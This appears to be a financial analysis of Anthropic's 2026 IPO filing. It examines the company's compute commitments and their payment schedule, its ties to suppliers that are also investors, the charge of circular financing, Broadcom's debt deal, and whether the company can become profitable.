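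### When the payments fall due

Anthropic gave a rough schedule with each of its November totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reported the first schedule, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported the second. The table's figures for the middle and last periods were calculated by subtraction.

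| Period | 2 November filing | 10 November filing | Average per year (10 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion | |

Anthropic expects to have incurred about half of the total by the end of 2030 ($447.5 billion in the first version and $451.6 billion in the second). Dividing $900.9 billion evenly over 19 years would give $47 billion a year, far too low for the late 2020s and too high for the years after.

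Payments peak before 2031 because many leases start between 2026 and 2028, and the chip leases last only five years. The Google and Microsoft contracts end in 2033 and the Amazon contract in 2036. Anthropic will probably spend much more than $30 billion a year on compute in the 2030s if its business is still growing, because it will need to replace the contracts that end.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean, or $39.4 billion at a yearly pace. The $69.8 billion due in the first 12 months is 77% more than that.

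Late deliveries could delay some payments. Sean points out that a cloud company earns the money only when a block of capacity is built, powered and ready to use. A six-month delay at a data centre would therefore delay Anthropic's bills, but it would also leave Anthropic short of compute in the meantime.

### Why Anthropic commits so early

Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have ordered the capacity for May 2026 between November 2024 and May 2025. Its quarterly revenue grew from $197 million to $787 million over roughly that period. By the second quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue was $11.6 billion, 15 to 59 times what it was when Anthropic would have placed those orders.

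Anthropic says in the S-1 that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past. It made up part of the shortfall by renting capacity at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion this way, about half of its total compute spending, and it told investors that such capacity cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts.

If short-term compute cost 50% more than compute under long contracts (a hypothetical rate), the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts. The $1.7 billion saving would have turned the quarter's $567 million operating loss into a profit of about $1.1 billion. Long commitments therefore save money as long as demand keeps growing, but if it doesn't, Anthropic must still pay for capacity it may not need.

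At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could lose customers to competitors if it bought too little computing capacity, and might not earn enough to pay for it if it bought too much. EconoTimes reports that he claimed to plan for growth near the 10th percentile, a level the company expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

At the end of that month, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases not yet started totaled about $105 billion. The total is now almost nine times as large. Quarterly revenue grew about eightfold between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so the increase in commitments doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic has become less cautious. A pessimistic revenue forecast made today would start from a much higher level, but it would also have to hold for much longer, since some of the newer contracts last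 20 years.

### From rented cloud to leased chips and dedicated data centres

Anthropic calls its move from cloud services to directly leased equipment "Anthropic Direct". Partner companies find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips itself. The first of these data centres opened in 2026. Anthropic named Fluidstack as one of the partners.

This lets Anthropic decide on the building and the chips at different times. In the S-1, it says the aim is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", meaning investments in AI chips. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully. For a $10 billion data centre, Anthropic could therefore commit to about $2 billion at first and decide on the other $8 billion when the building is nearly ready. By then it would know more about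 demand and could choose the best chips available. It already runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

Anthropic expects the approach to bring "long-term economic advantages" and to make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it. It also pays for little of the construction up front. In the first half of 2026 it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, while its commitments under leases that had not yet started grew by $271 billion. Landlords, developers and chip suppliers raise most of the money, and Anthropic's promise to pay rent helps them borrow it.

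In return, Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud company would normally manage. Some of its power and data centre agreements last 20 years, with payments that rise every year. At a hypothetical 3% a year, the payment in year 20 would be 75% higher than in year 1. Some planned sites will burn natural gas to generate their own electricity, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no cap on the price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre company's contract to buy power, and has publicly promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

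The difference in contract lengths may be the largest of these risks. If Anthropic no longer needed a site when its first five-year chip lease ended, it could still owe 15 years of payments for the building and for power under a 20-year agreement. It might be able to pass the site on to another company, since power for data centres is scarce. But if demand for AI had fallen everywhere, other AI companies would probably be trying to get rid of their sites too.

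## Suppliers that are also investors, distributors and competitors

Some of Anthropic's compute suppliers also own part of the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers, buy it for their own use, and develop competing models.

The table shows the roles of five suppliers. The two percentages are stakes in Anthropic at the listing, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

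| | Shareholder | Compute supplier | Sales channel | Customer | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | yes | yes | yes | Nova models |
| Google | 13.4% | yes | yes | yes | Gemini models |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes | own models, and a stake in OpenAI |
| SpaceX | none known | yes | through Cursor | through Cursor | Grok models |
| AMD | up to $5 billion | yes | no | none known | no |

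SpaceX was already a competitor of Anthropic, but it took on two of its other roles only in August 2026, when it bought Cursor. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in the AI race.

Seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic stock in a private sale alongside the IPO, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC agreed to buy the other $6 billion between them.

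The shares in that sale have no voting rights, and neither do Amazon's and Google's stakes. As shareholders, suppliers therefore have little say in Anthropic's affairs, but their contracts give them a good deal of influence.

### Where their interests diverge

Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that the many roles of Amazon, Google and Microsoft create incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, Reuters reported. In the final prospectus, Anthropic specifies that cloud companies might prioritize their own need for chips, or the needs of Anthropic competitors they have invested in, over Anthropic's. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms.

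Owning shares in Anthropic gives Google only a weak reason to want Claude to succeed. If a Google Cloud customer spends $100 on Gemini, and the model costs $50 to run (an invented figure), Google keeps $50. If the customer spends the $100 on Claude instead, with the same running cost, Google keeps a fee of about $16, at the average rate for 2025. Anthropic has $34 left after the fee and running cost, and Google's 13.4% share of that is worth less than $5. Google also earns something from renting chips to Anthropic, but it would receive much of that rent anyway because their contract sets minimum payments.

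Google still has good reasons not to sideline Claude. QbitAI points out that many businesses want several models and would find it costly to replace one, so a cloud company that hid Claude could lose the fee and annoy the customer. But Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she led the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, according to Lichtenberg.

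The suppliers also depend on Anthropic to very different degrees. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments equals 63% of total revenue at SpaceX, 39% at Broadcom, 4.1% at Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon. SpaceX would find it hard to replace Anthropic, which may give Anthropic some protection against SpaceX's right to cancel at 90 days' notice. Amazon would lose little revenue without Anthropic, but would notice a fall in the value of its Anthropic shares.

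### Following Amazon's money

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic since 2023, by Lichtenberg's count. It first bought convertible notes at $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, prices that now look tiny. In April 2026 it bought another $5 billion of stock and offered up to $15 billion more. Zinner reports that Anthropic can draw the $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as it reaches milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. In effect, Amazon invests more as Anthropic takes on more of its capacity.

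Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing by April 2036, about six times the $18 billion Amazon has invested in it. The minimum payments average $11 billion a year, so Amazon's investment would cover about 20 months of them.

Some of that money comes from customers who buy Claude through Amazon, which deducts a fee. In 2025 Anthropic sold $2.16 billion of Claude through cloud marketplaces and paid $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar, according to QbitAI. The marketplaces were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of the year, so a dispute with one could delay cash that customers had already paid.

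The fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic made nearly half of its $16.3 billion in revenue through marketplaces in those six months, so the cloud companies would have kept at least a third of those sales. Either their share of each sale has roughly doubled, or the figure includes other kinds of payment.

Amazon also records gains when its stake in Anthropic rises in value. Its gains on stakes in private companies between January and September 2026 were $62.9 billion, mostly from Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion on 30 September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon. Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its own stake. At the offering price, Amazon and Google together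 had a paper gain of about $260 billion on roughly $51 billion invested, without counting all of Amazon's notes.

These gains raise reported profits but bring in no cash until the shares are sold. They also make Amazon's investment look successful even if its cloud business never earns much from Anthropic.

### AMD's shares and chips

According to the draft, AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and to supply computing capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion. Forkast puts the capacity at two gigawatts of AMD's MI450 chips.

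If AMD buys the full $5 billion of stock and Anthropic spends $20 billion, a quarter of that spending could be AMD's own money. AMD could have ended up with a similar amount of cash by cutting its price by 25%.

| | Price cut of 25% | Full price and a $5 billion stock purchase |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's revenue | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Net cash AMD receives | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Anthropic shares AMD owns | none | $5 billion |

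Buying Anthropic's stock is more attractive to AMD than cutting its price, as long as the shares keep their value. AMD reports a third more revenue, avoids setting a lower price that other customers might demand, and profits if Anthropic does well. If Anthropic fails, AMD loses both a customer and its investment.

Anthropic had $131 billion by the middle of 2026, far more than the whole AMD contract, so it didn't need AMD's money to pay for the chips. It more likely accepted the investment because a supplier with a stake has a reason to deliver on time, although neither company's reasons are public.

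### The charge of circular financing

Circular financing means that a supplier invests in a customer, or lends to it, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Rahmoune (2026), in *Anthropic obtient de Broadcom jusqu’à 42 milliards de dollars*, calls Broadcom's loan to Anthropic a perfect illustration of it. Critics worry that such deals make demand for AI look larger than it is. Their argument runs as follows:

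1. A supplier gives an AI company money.
2. The AI company spends the money on the supplier's chips or computing.
3. The supplier reports this as revenue, and investors take it as evidence of demand.
4. Both companies become more valuable, which makes it easier to finance the next deal.
5. Part of the reported demand therefore exists only because suppliers pay for it, and will disappear when they stop.

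The first two premises are true of several Anthropic deals. Broadcom's notes can replace only the rent for Broadcom's chips, and Amazon's further financing depends on capacity milestones.

The loop could inflate revenue a lot at Broadcom, which expects Anthropic to become its largest customer for AI computing in 2027, but hardly at all at Amazon, where Anthropic's yearly commitment is 1.5% of sales.

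Suppliers have helped raise Anthropic's valuation by buying its shares, but so have investment firms. Firms such as Altimeter and Sequoia led the $65 billion funding round in May 2026, which valued the company at $965 billion, according to inter.capital. These firms don't sell chips to Anthropic, so overpaying for its shares would not have won them any sales.

The conclusion depends on who has actually paid for Anthropic's computing.

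### Partners' cash and customers' payments

Amazon and Google had invested about $41 billion in Anthropic before the listing, slightly more than its revenue of about $38 billion from all customers between the start of 2023 and September 2026. This simple comparison seems to support the critics.

But by the middle of 2026, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. Its compute and infrastructure costs since 2023 came to about $19 billion by then. Even if all of that $10 billion had come from suppliers and gone to compute, other money would have covered almost half of the bill. Nearly all of that other money must have come from customers.

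The balance has also changed over time. The compute figures below are approximate, because some come from Anthropic's published ratios of compute to revenue.

| | 2023 to 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | $10.2 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Revenue minus those costs | −$5.2 billion | $14.4 billion |

In the first period, customers paid for less than half of the computing. Amazon alone invested $8.0 billion in notes over those years, according to Cape Fear Advisors, more than Anthropic's entire revenue. The charge of circular financing fairly described much of the business then. In 2026, customers have paid for all of the computing, with $14.4 billion left over for other costs.

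Some of this revenue comes from Anthropic's partners, who are also its customers. But Amazon and Google, which PitchBook (2026) calls Anthropic's "largest revenue counterparties", mostly resell Claude to their own customers.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even if those five were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and AMD, other customers would have paid about $25 billion, well above the $18.8 billion cost of compute.

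A broader version of the charge is harder to rule out. Some of Anthropic's customers are startups that pay for Claude with their investors' money, and a few of those investors may be the same technology companies. If startup funding dried up, this part of the demand, whose size is unknown, would shrink too.

This circular financing could also become more important again. Google's offer of up to $20 billion in further financing falls by up to $10 billion because Google bought shares at the listing. If $10 billion remains, the unused financing from Google, Amazon and Broadcom totals up to $67 billion, close to the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the twelve months from September 2026. Anthropic may never draw most of it, and much of Broadcom's part becomes useful only as chips arrive. But if Anthropic relied on this financing to pay its suppliers, its compute spending would be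 a much weaker sign of customer demand.

### Vendor financing as an ordinary practice

Defenders of these deals reply that suppliers have always helped customers to buy, as when carmakers lend to drivers and aircraft makers finance airlines. In KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, an analyst at Seaport Research says that Nvidia has used its strong finances to promote chip sales in recent years and that "Broadcom is having to follow suit".

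A car loan is unobjectionable because the driver wants the car and repays the lender from wages. In 2024, Anthropic's revenue covered only about a sixth of its compute costs. Its revenue now exceeds those costs, which makes the comparison to a car loan much more convincing.

Vendor financing can be risky even though it is common. Around 2000, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to young phone companies. Internet traffic was growing, but many of the borrowers had built more capacity than they could sell. When those borrowers went bankrupt, the equipment makers lost the loans and the future orders. Anthropic could face the same problem, even with real customers and fast growth, if its commitments grew even faster.

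Ehsan (2026), in *Broadcom Is Lending One of Its Biggest Customers $42 Billion*, raises both concerns, asking whether the loan turns cash into guaranteed revenue or moves a borrower's risk onto Broadcom's shareholders. The loan can do both. Evidence from 2026 eases most of the concern about false demand, but not the concern about risk.

### Who loses if Anthropic cannot pay

In August 2026, Broadcom was in talks with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion of debt for AI chips for Anthropic and others, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026). On 26 October, Broadcom and its partners announced a $63 billion deal for Anthropic alone, with Blackstone, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

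According to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a new company set up only for this deal borrows the money and buys Broadcom's chips and networking equipment. It leases them to Anthropic from 2027 and uses the rent to repay its lenders. This way Anthropic doesn't have to pay for the chips upfront, and Broadcom doesn't have to wait years to be paid in full.

About $43.5 billion of the money is senior debt, which the new company must repay first. Broadcom provides "residual value support" to the senior lenders, meaning it covers losses if the chips are worth too little. The lenders can therefore rely on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's, and presumably charge less interest.

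The table is based on a scenario in which Anthropic stops paying before the new company has repaid anything, and the chips can be sold for $30 billion. In this scenario, the other $19.5 billion is junior debt, and Broadcom's support covers the senior lenders in full but nobody else. The actual terms may differ.

| | Amount owed | Received from selling the chips | Received from Broadcom | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
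| Senior lenders | $43.5 billion | $30.0 billion | $13.5 billion | none |
| Junior lenders | $19.5 billion | none | none | $19.5 billion |
| Broadcom | | | | $13.5 billion |

Broadcom would still have the money it received for the chips, so it might not lose on the deal as a whole. But it also guaranteed up to $29 billion in an earlier $35 billion deal for Anthropic's chips. If its support for the new deal covers all the senior debt and Anthropic also uses the full $42 billion in notes, Broadcom's exposure could reach about $114 billion, roughly the revenue it expects from all its AI chips in fiscal 2027. That figure is a maximum, since the amounts may overlap and the chips would have some value, but it explains why the credit rating agency Moody's warned about several such deals in a short time.

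These losses would also tend to happen at the same time. Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI has fallen, and used AI chips would then be cheap. Broadcom would have to pay on its guarantees just as it lost its largest AI customer.

Anthropic's access to credit could shrink when it needs the money most. KSL reports from the draft that certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due immediately and restrict its use of Broadcom's $42 billion to cover them. Google can also postpone part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

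Amazon is better protected than most creditors. When its remaining notes mature, it can recover the principal by deducting it from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements, according to Zinner. If those agreements cover marketplace sales, Amazon could keep customers' payments for Claude until it had recovered its $6.2 billion, while other creditors waited. But Amazon has much more at stake in its shares, which would probably have lost most of their value long before it needed to do this.

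## Whether a frontier AI company can turn a profit

Anthropic will be able to pay its suppliers and lenders only if Claude eventually earns enough money. The company had an operating loss in the first quarter of 2026, an operating profit of $974 million in the second and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Over the nine months, it lost $1.26 billion from operations, or about 4% of revenue, compared with 176% in 2025.

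The approximate figures in the table come from subtraction or from published ratios and margins.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | about $3.4 billion | about $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| All other operating costs | about $3.0 billion | about $5.0 billion | about $7.7 billion |
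| Operating result | $1.67 billion loss | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating result | about $0.6 billion loss | about $2.2 billion profit | about $2.5 billion profit |

### Why the profit disappeared in the third quarter

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but compute costs rose by about $4.3 billion and other operating costs by about $2.6 billion. According to Rijo, Anthropic mainly blames $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

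Either one could explain the loss. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Short-term compute would also have been enough if it cost just 13% more than the same capacity under long contracts:

extra cost = $5.0 billion − ($5.0 billion ÷ 1.13) = about $0.58 billion

The donation charge has little bearing on whether Claude is profitable. Azhar (2026) predicted in *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* that payments to the company's foundation might cause a marginal loss in the third quarter, and he probably meant this charge. "Payments" is slightly misleading, because Anthropic gave no cash. The charge could well recur, since employees may donate more now that their shares are publicly traded.

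Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated data centres open, Nolan reported. That should improve the margin, but Anthropic will have to pay for the new capacity over many years, whereas it could drop the short-term capacity fairly soon.

The decline was smaller in the adjusted figures, which leave out stock-based pay and donations. Adjusted profit rose slightly, while the margin fell from 19% to 15%. The final result was better than the 11% third-quarter margin that Bloomberg had given before the accounts were ready and that Mowshowitz cited in late October.

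### Cash flow and cash on hand

Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, or about $3.45 billion after spending on equipment. By the end of September, operating cash flow for the year had reached $6.6 billion, up from minus $2 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra.

About $2.7 billion of that came in the third quarter, when Anthropic reported an operating loss. Most of the difference comes from stock-based pay and donation matching, which together added about $3.1 billion to costs without using cash. Adding them back turns the loss into a surplus of about $2.5 billion.

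Free cash flow may become a less useful measure as Anthropic leases more of its chips. Under US accounting rules, a company counts part of its payments on some leases as debt repayment, which free cash flow excludes. Rent that Anthropic covers with notes to Broadcom also doesn't reduce free cash flow at first, because it uses no cash. The company could report healthy free cash flow while its debts to chip suppliers grew.

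Reports of how much money Anthropic holds range from $122 billion to almost $147 billion, mostly because they use different dates and count different things.

| Amount | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $122 billion | 30 June 2026 | cash and short-term investments |
| $131.9 billion | 30 September 2026 | $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments |
| $146.6 billion | 30 September 2026 | the same, plus $14.8 billion that Anthropic could borrow under a credit line |

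Tully took the $122 billion from the first public S-1, whose accounts run through June. Mowshowitz found $131 billion in the same filing. He may have included about $9 billion of longer-term investments, but this is a guess. If so, some of those investments may have come close enough to maturity over the summer to count as short-term. That would help explain why cash and short-term investments rose by about $10 billion in that period, far more than operations brought in. New money from investors could also explain the rise.

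The best figure for the money Anthropic held at the end of September is $132 billion, which excludes its credit line because that is only a right to borrow. The listing then added about $81 billion before fees, if all the shares on offer were new, and the private sale to suppliers added another $26 billion. That makes roughly $239 billion, more than three times what Anthropic has to pay under its commitments in the twelve months from September.

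### Compute efficiency

Compute efficiency, the filing's ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure costs, has to be above 1.0 before any revenue is left for salaries and other costs. Anthropic passed 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | 0.57 |
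| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.95 billion | 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 |

Tully gives two values for sales per dollar of infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, 0.69 and "67 cents". The compute costs in the table support 0.69.

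Most of the improvement came in two quarters. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 132% while compute costs rose by only 15%, probably because Anthropic was using capacity it had already ordered. By the third quarter that spare capacity was gone, and compute costs rose faster than revenue, by 78% compared with 47%.

In the second quarter, Anthropic spent an extra 32 cents on compute for each extra dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, that rose to 80 cents. Some of the increase came from the premium on short-term capacity, and some may have gone to training models that will earn money later.

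Anthropic prefers a longer, year-on-year comparison. The company pointed out in its filing that third-quarter revenue rose 1,127% from a year earlier, while compute costs rose only 382%, according to *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026). Both comparisons are correct, but the yearly one doesn't show the fall from 2.08 to 1.72.

The ratio of revenue to compute spending that Anthropic needs to break even depends on its other costs. In the third quarter these took 45% of revenue, which left 55% for compute, so the company needed a ratio of about 1.8. Without the donation charge, other costs would have been 33% of revenue and a ratio of 1.5 would have been enough. Anthropic can therefore make a profit at a lower ratio than it reached in the second quarter, as long as its other costs keep falling relative to revenue.

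### Whether demand will keep growing

In the second quarter, Anthropic had 52 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying for compute. The case for lasting profit is that more of those 52 cents will become profit if revenue grows faster than the company's other costs. This requires demand to keep growing, computing costs per task to fall faster than prices, and training costs to grow more slowly than sales.

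Demand has the best record of the four, since revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. But much of that demand comes from companies that are still finding out what AI is worth to them. *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who sees "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the technology sector. Slok found that revenue per worker and profit margins have risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. He expects companies to increasingly treat tokens as a cost to hold down.

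Apollo has discussed financing chips for Anthropic, so Slok has no obvious reason to understate demand. But even if every dollar spent on Claude had saved two, the effect would be hard to see in his average profit margins, because Anthropic's revenue over the past year was well under 1% of S&P 500 companies' sales.

The objection becomes stronger as Anthropic grows. A company might not check closely what it gets for $100,000 of tokens, but it will for $10 million. Anthropic needs many customers to increase their spending that much, so it needs them to see a return.

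### Whether each task will get cheaper to run

The price of a given level of AI capability falls roughly tenfold a year, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026). A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, sold for $60 in 2021 and 6 cents in 2024. Sellers could hardly have cut prices a thousandfold unless their own costs had also fallen.

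Anthropic may not get the full benefit of falling computing costs, because its leases fix what it pays for particular chips. Suppose it rents a set of chips for $100 a month and runs 1,000 tasks on them, at 10 cents each. Better software doubles the number of tasks and cuts the cost to 5 cents. Then new chips come out that can run 4,000 tasks for the same rent, even without the better software. A competitor that leases them pays 2.5 cents a task, while Anthropic still pays 5 cents until its lease ends.

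Software has improved enough that old chips can stay useful for years, and Anthropic will keep signing new leases. The risk is greatest if growth stops, because most of its chips would then be old ones under contracts from the late 2020s.

Cheaper computing also helps every competitor. It raises Anthropic's profit only if the company doesn't have to pass the whole saving on to its customers.

### Whether prices will hold against cheap models

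Customers can already buy much cheaper models than Claude. The usual defence of Anthropic's prices is that what a customer really pays for is a finished task. PitchBook (2026) puts this in a formula:

cost per finished task = cost of one attempt × expected number of attempts

A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. PitchBook's typical task uses 60,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output per attempt, which would cost 48 cents with Claude Opus 5.5. A model at a quarter of the price would cost 12 cents per attempt, so it would be cheaper than Opus unless it needed at least four attempts. PitchBook claims that such a model is no cheaper if it needs three, but by its own formula three attempts would cost 36 cents.

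The argument is much stronger when it includes the staff time needed to detect failed attempts. The success rates and the $1 of staff time per failure below are invented.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Model at a quarter of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.48 | $0.12 |
| Success rate | 90% | 33% |
| Average number of attempts | 1.1 | 3 |
| Token cost per finished task | $0.53 | $0.36 |
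| Total with $1 of staff time per failure | $0.64 | $2.36 |

PitchBook also notes that a model which misreads a task once is likely to misread it again, so the weaker model probably needs more attempts than the formula gives.

Anthropic can therefore charge more where mistakes are expensive, but only while cheap models fail more often. If the cheap model also succeeded 90% of the time, it would cost 24 cents per task, compared with 64 cents for Opus, and most customers would have little reason to pay for Claude.

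Open-weight models are the main threat here, because any cloud company can run them without having to recover the cost of training them. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the large open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Sacra notes that American companies now offer it on servers in the United States and promise to retain no data, which removes one reason for a business to avoid a Chinese model.

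OpenAI has also cut prices. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed in one week of August, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that token counts don't measure spending, and a cheap model can lead in tokens while earning less money.

Nicolas accepts that each model is a commodity whose price falls towards zero, but thinks the companies that make them can still do well if they stay ahead. They have little time to do so, because by his figures the price of a given capability falls tenfold a year, or by about two thirds in six months. Anthropic can hold its prices only by regularly replacing its models with better ones.

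### Whether training costs will grow more slowly than sales

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so each model has to earn back its training cost quickly. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and sells for six months, with $2 billion of revenue and $1 billion of inference costs each month. Its profit is $3 billion. If a competitor catches up after two months and Anthropic has to cut its price by 30% with no change in usage, the model earns only $400 million a month after inference costs for the remaining four months, and its total profit falls to $0.6 billion.

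A short lead hurts because Anthropic has already paid for training by the time a competitor catches up. It cannot respond by training less, because its next model would be late or worse. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the S-1 that its future depends on using AI to improve AI and warns that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If that works, each improvement could cost much less in research. But competitors would have the same tools, and everyone might spend the savings on more experiments.

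The figures so far don't settle the question, because the compute totals combine training and inference. The 78% jump in compute costs in the third quarter could reflect a large training run, expensive short-term capacity or more customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their compute, so that the public can follow how fast the technology is moving. Regular reports would also show investors whether training's share of compute was shrinking as sales grew, which the optimistic case depends on.

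### How much revenue the commitments require

Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of its commitments between the end of September 2026 and the end of 2030. Spread over those four and a quarter years, that is about $105 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, compute cost 48% of revenue. To keep it at that share, Anthropic would need revenue of about $219 billion a year:

required revenue = yearly payments ÷ compute's share of revenue = $105 billion ÷ 0.48

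That is 2.7 times its run rate of $81 billion at the end of October.

Both inputs are uncertain. Anthropic might cancel some contracts, or suppliers might deliver late. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside the total, some of which would be due before 2031. The table shows the annual revenue Anthropic would need in each case.

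| Yearly payments | Compute at 40% of revenue | At 48% | At 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $79 billion (a quarter of the payments fall away) | $197 billion | $165 billion | $136 billion |
| $105 billion (as scheduled) | $263 billion | $219 billion | $182 billion |
| $126 billion (half of the extra $175 billion added) | $315 billion | $262 billion | $217 billion |
| $146 billion (all of it added) | $366 billion | $305 billion | $253 billion |

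The right-hand column assumes less efficient use of compute but has a lower revenue target, because a company that spends 58% of its revenue on compute needs less revenue to pay a given compute bill. Such a company also has less left for everything else. Compute took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, when Anthropic made its operating loss, so the targets in that column represent something closer to breaking even than to a comfortable profit.

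Because $219 billion is an average, Anthropic can start below it and make up the difference later. If revenue grows at a constant rate from $81 billion, it has to grow by about 50% a year to reach that average, and would end 2030 at more than $450 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter alone, but sustaining even 50% a year will be much harder when the company is several times larger.

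The next table shows what happens if growth is slower and Anthropic still spends 48% of its revenue on compute.

| Yearly growth from $81 billion | Average revenue | Available for compute per year | Total shortfall by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $81 billion | $39 billion | $282 billion |
| 30% | $149 billion | $71 billion | $144 billion |
| 50% | $216 billion | $104 billion | $6 billion |

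Anthropic's reserves of roughly $239 billion could cover the shortfall at 30% growth, but not at zero growth. Using them would mean paying for some of its computing with investors' money rather than revenue from customers. Anthropic could therefore miss the $219 billion by a wide margin and still pay its suppliers, but it would probably not be profitable.

Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the first year, which ends in September 2027. For that to be 48% of revenue, it would need about $145 billion of revenue that year, and sales would have to rise by about 33% every quarter. For it to be 58%, sales would have to rise by about 24% every quarter. Growth in October was faster than either rate, but that was only one month. More losses in 2027 are therefore quite possible even if the business does well, and they would not by themselves show that the plan had failed.

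All these sums are lower limits on what Anthropic will spend. Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has committed to, and he is almost certainly right if revenue reaches $450 billion.

### The sceptics and the optimists

John Gruber, a technology blogger, had seen only the leaked 2025 figures when he wrote about Anthropic at the end of September. He concluded that revenue was rising because the company was "selling compute at a loss", and that costs were growing even faster. He was right about 2025 in dollar terms, since operating costs rose by $9.3 billion and revenue by $4.2 billion. But revenue grew about four times as fast as costs in percentage terms, which is why Anthropic's finances could change so quickly. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent less than half of its revenue on compute, so it was not selling Claude at a loss overall.

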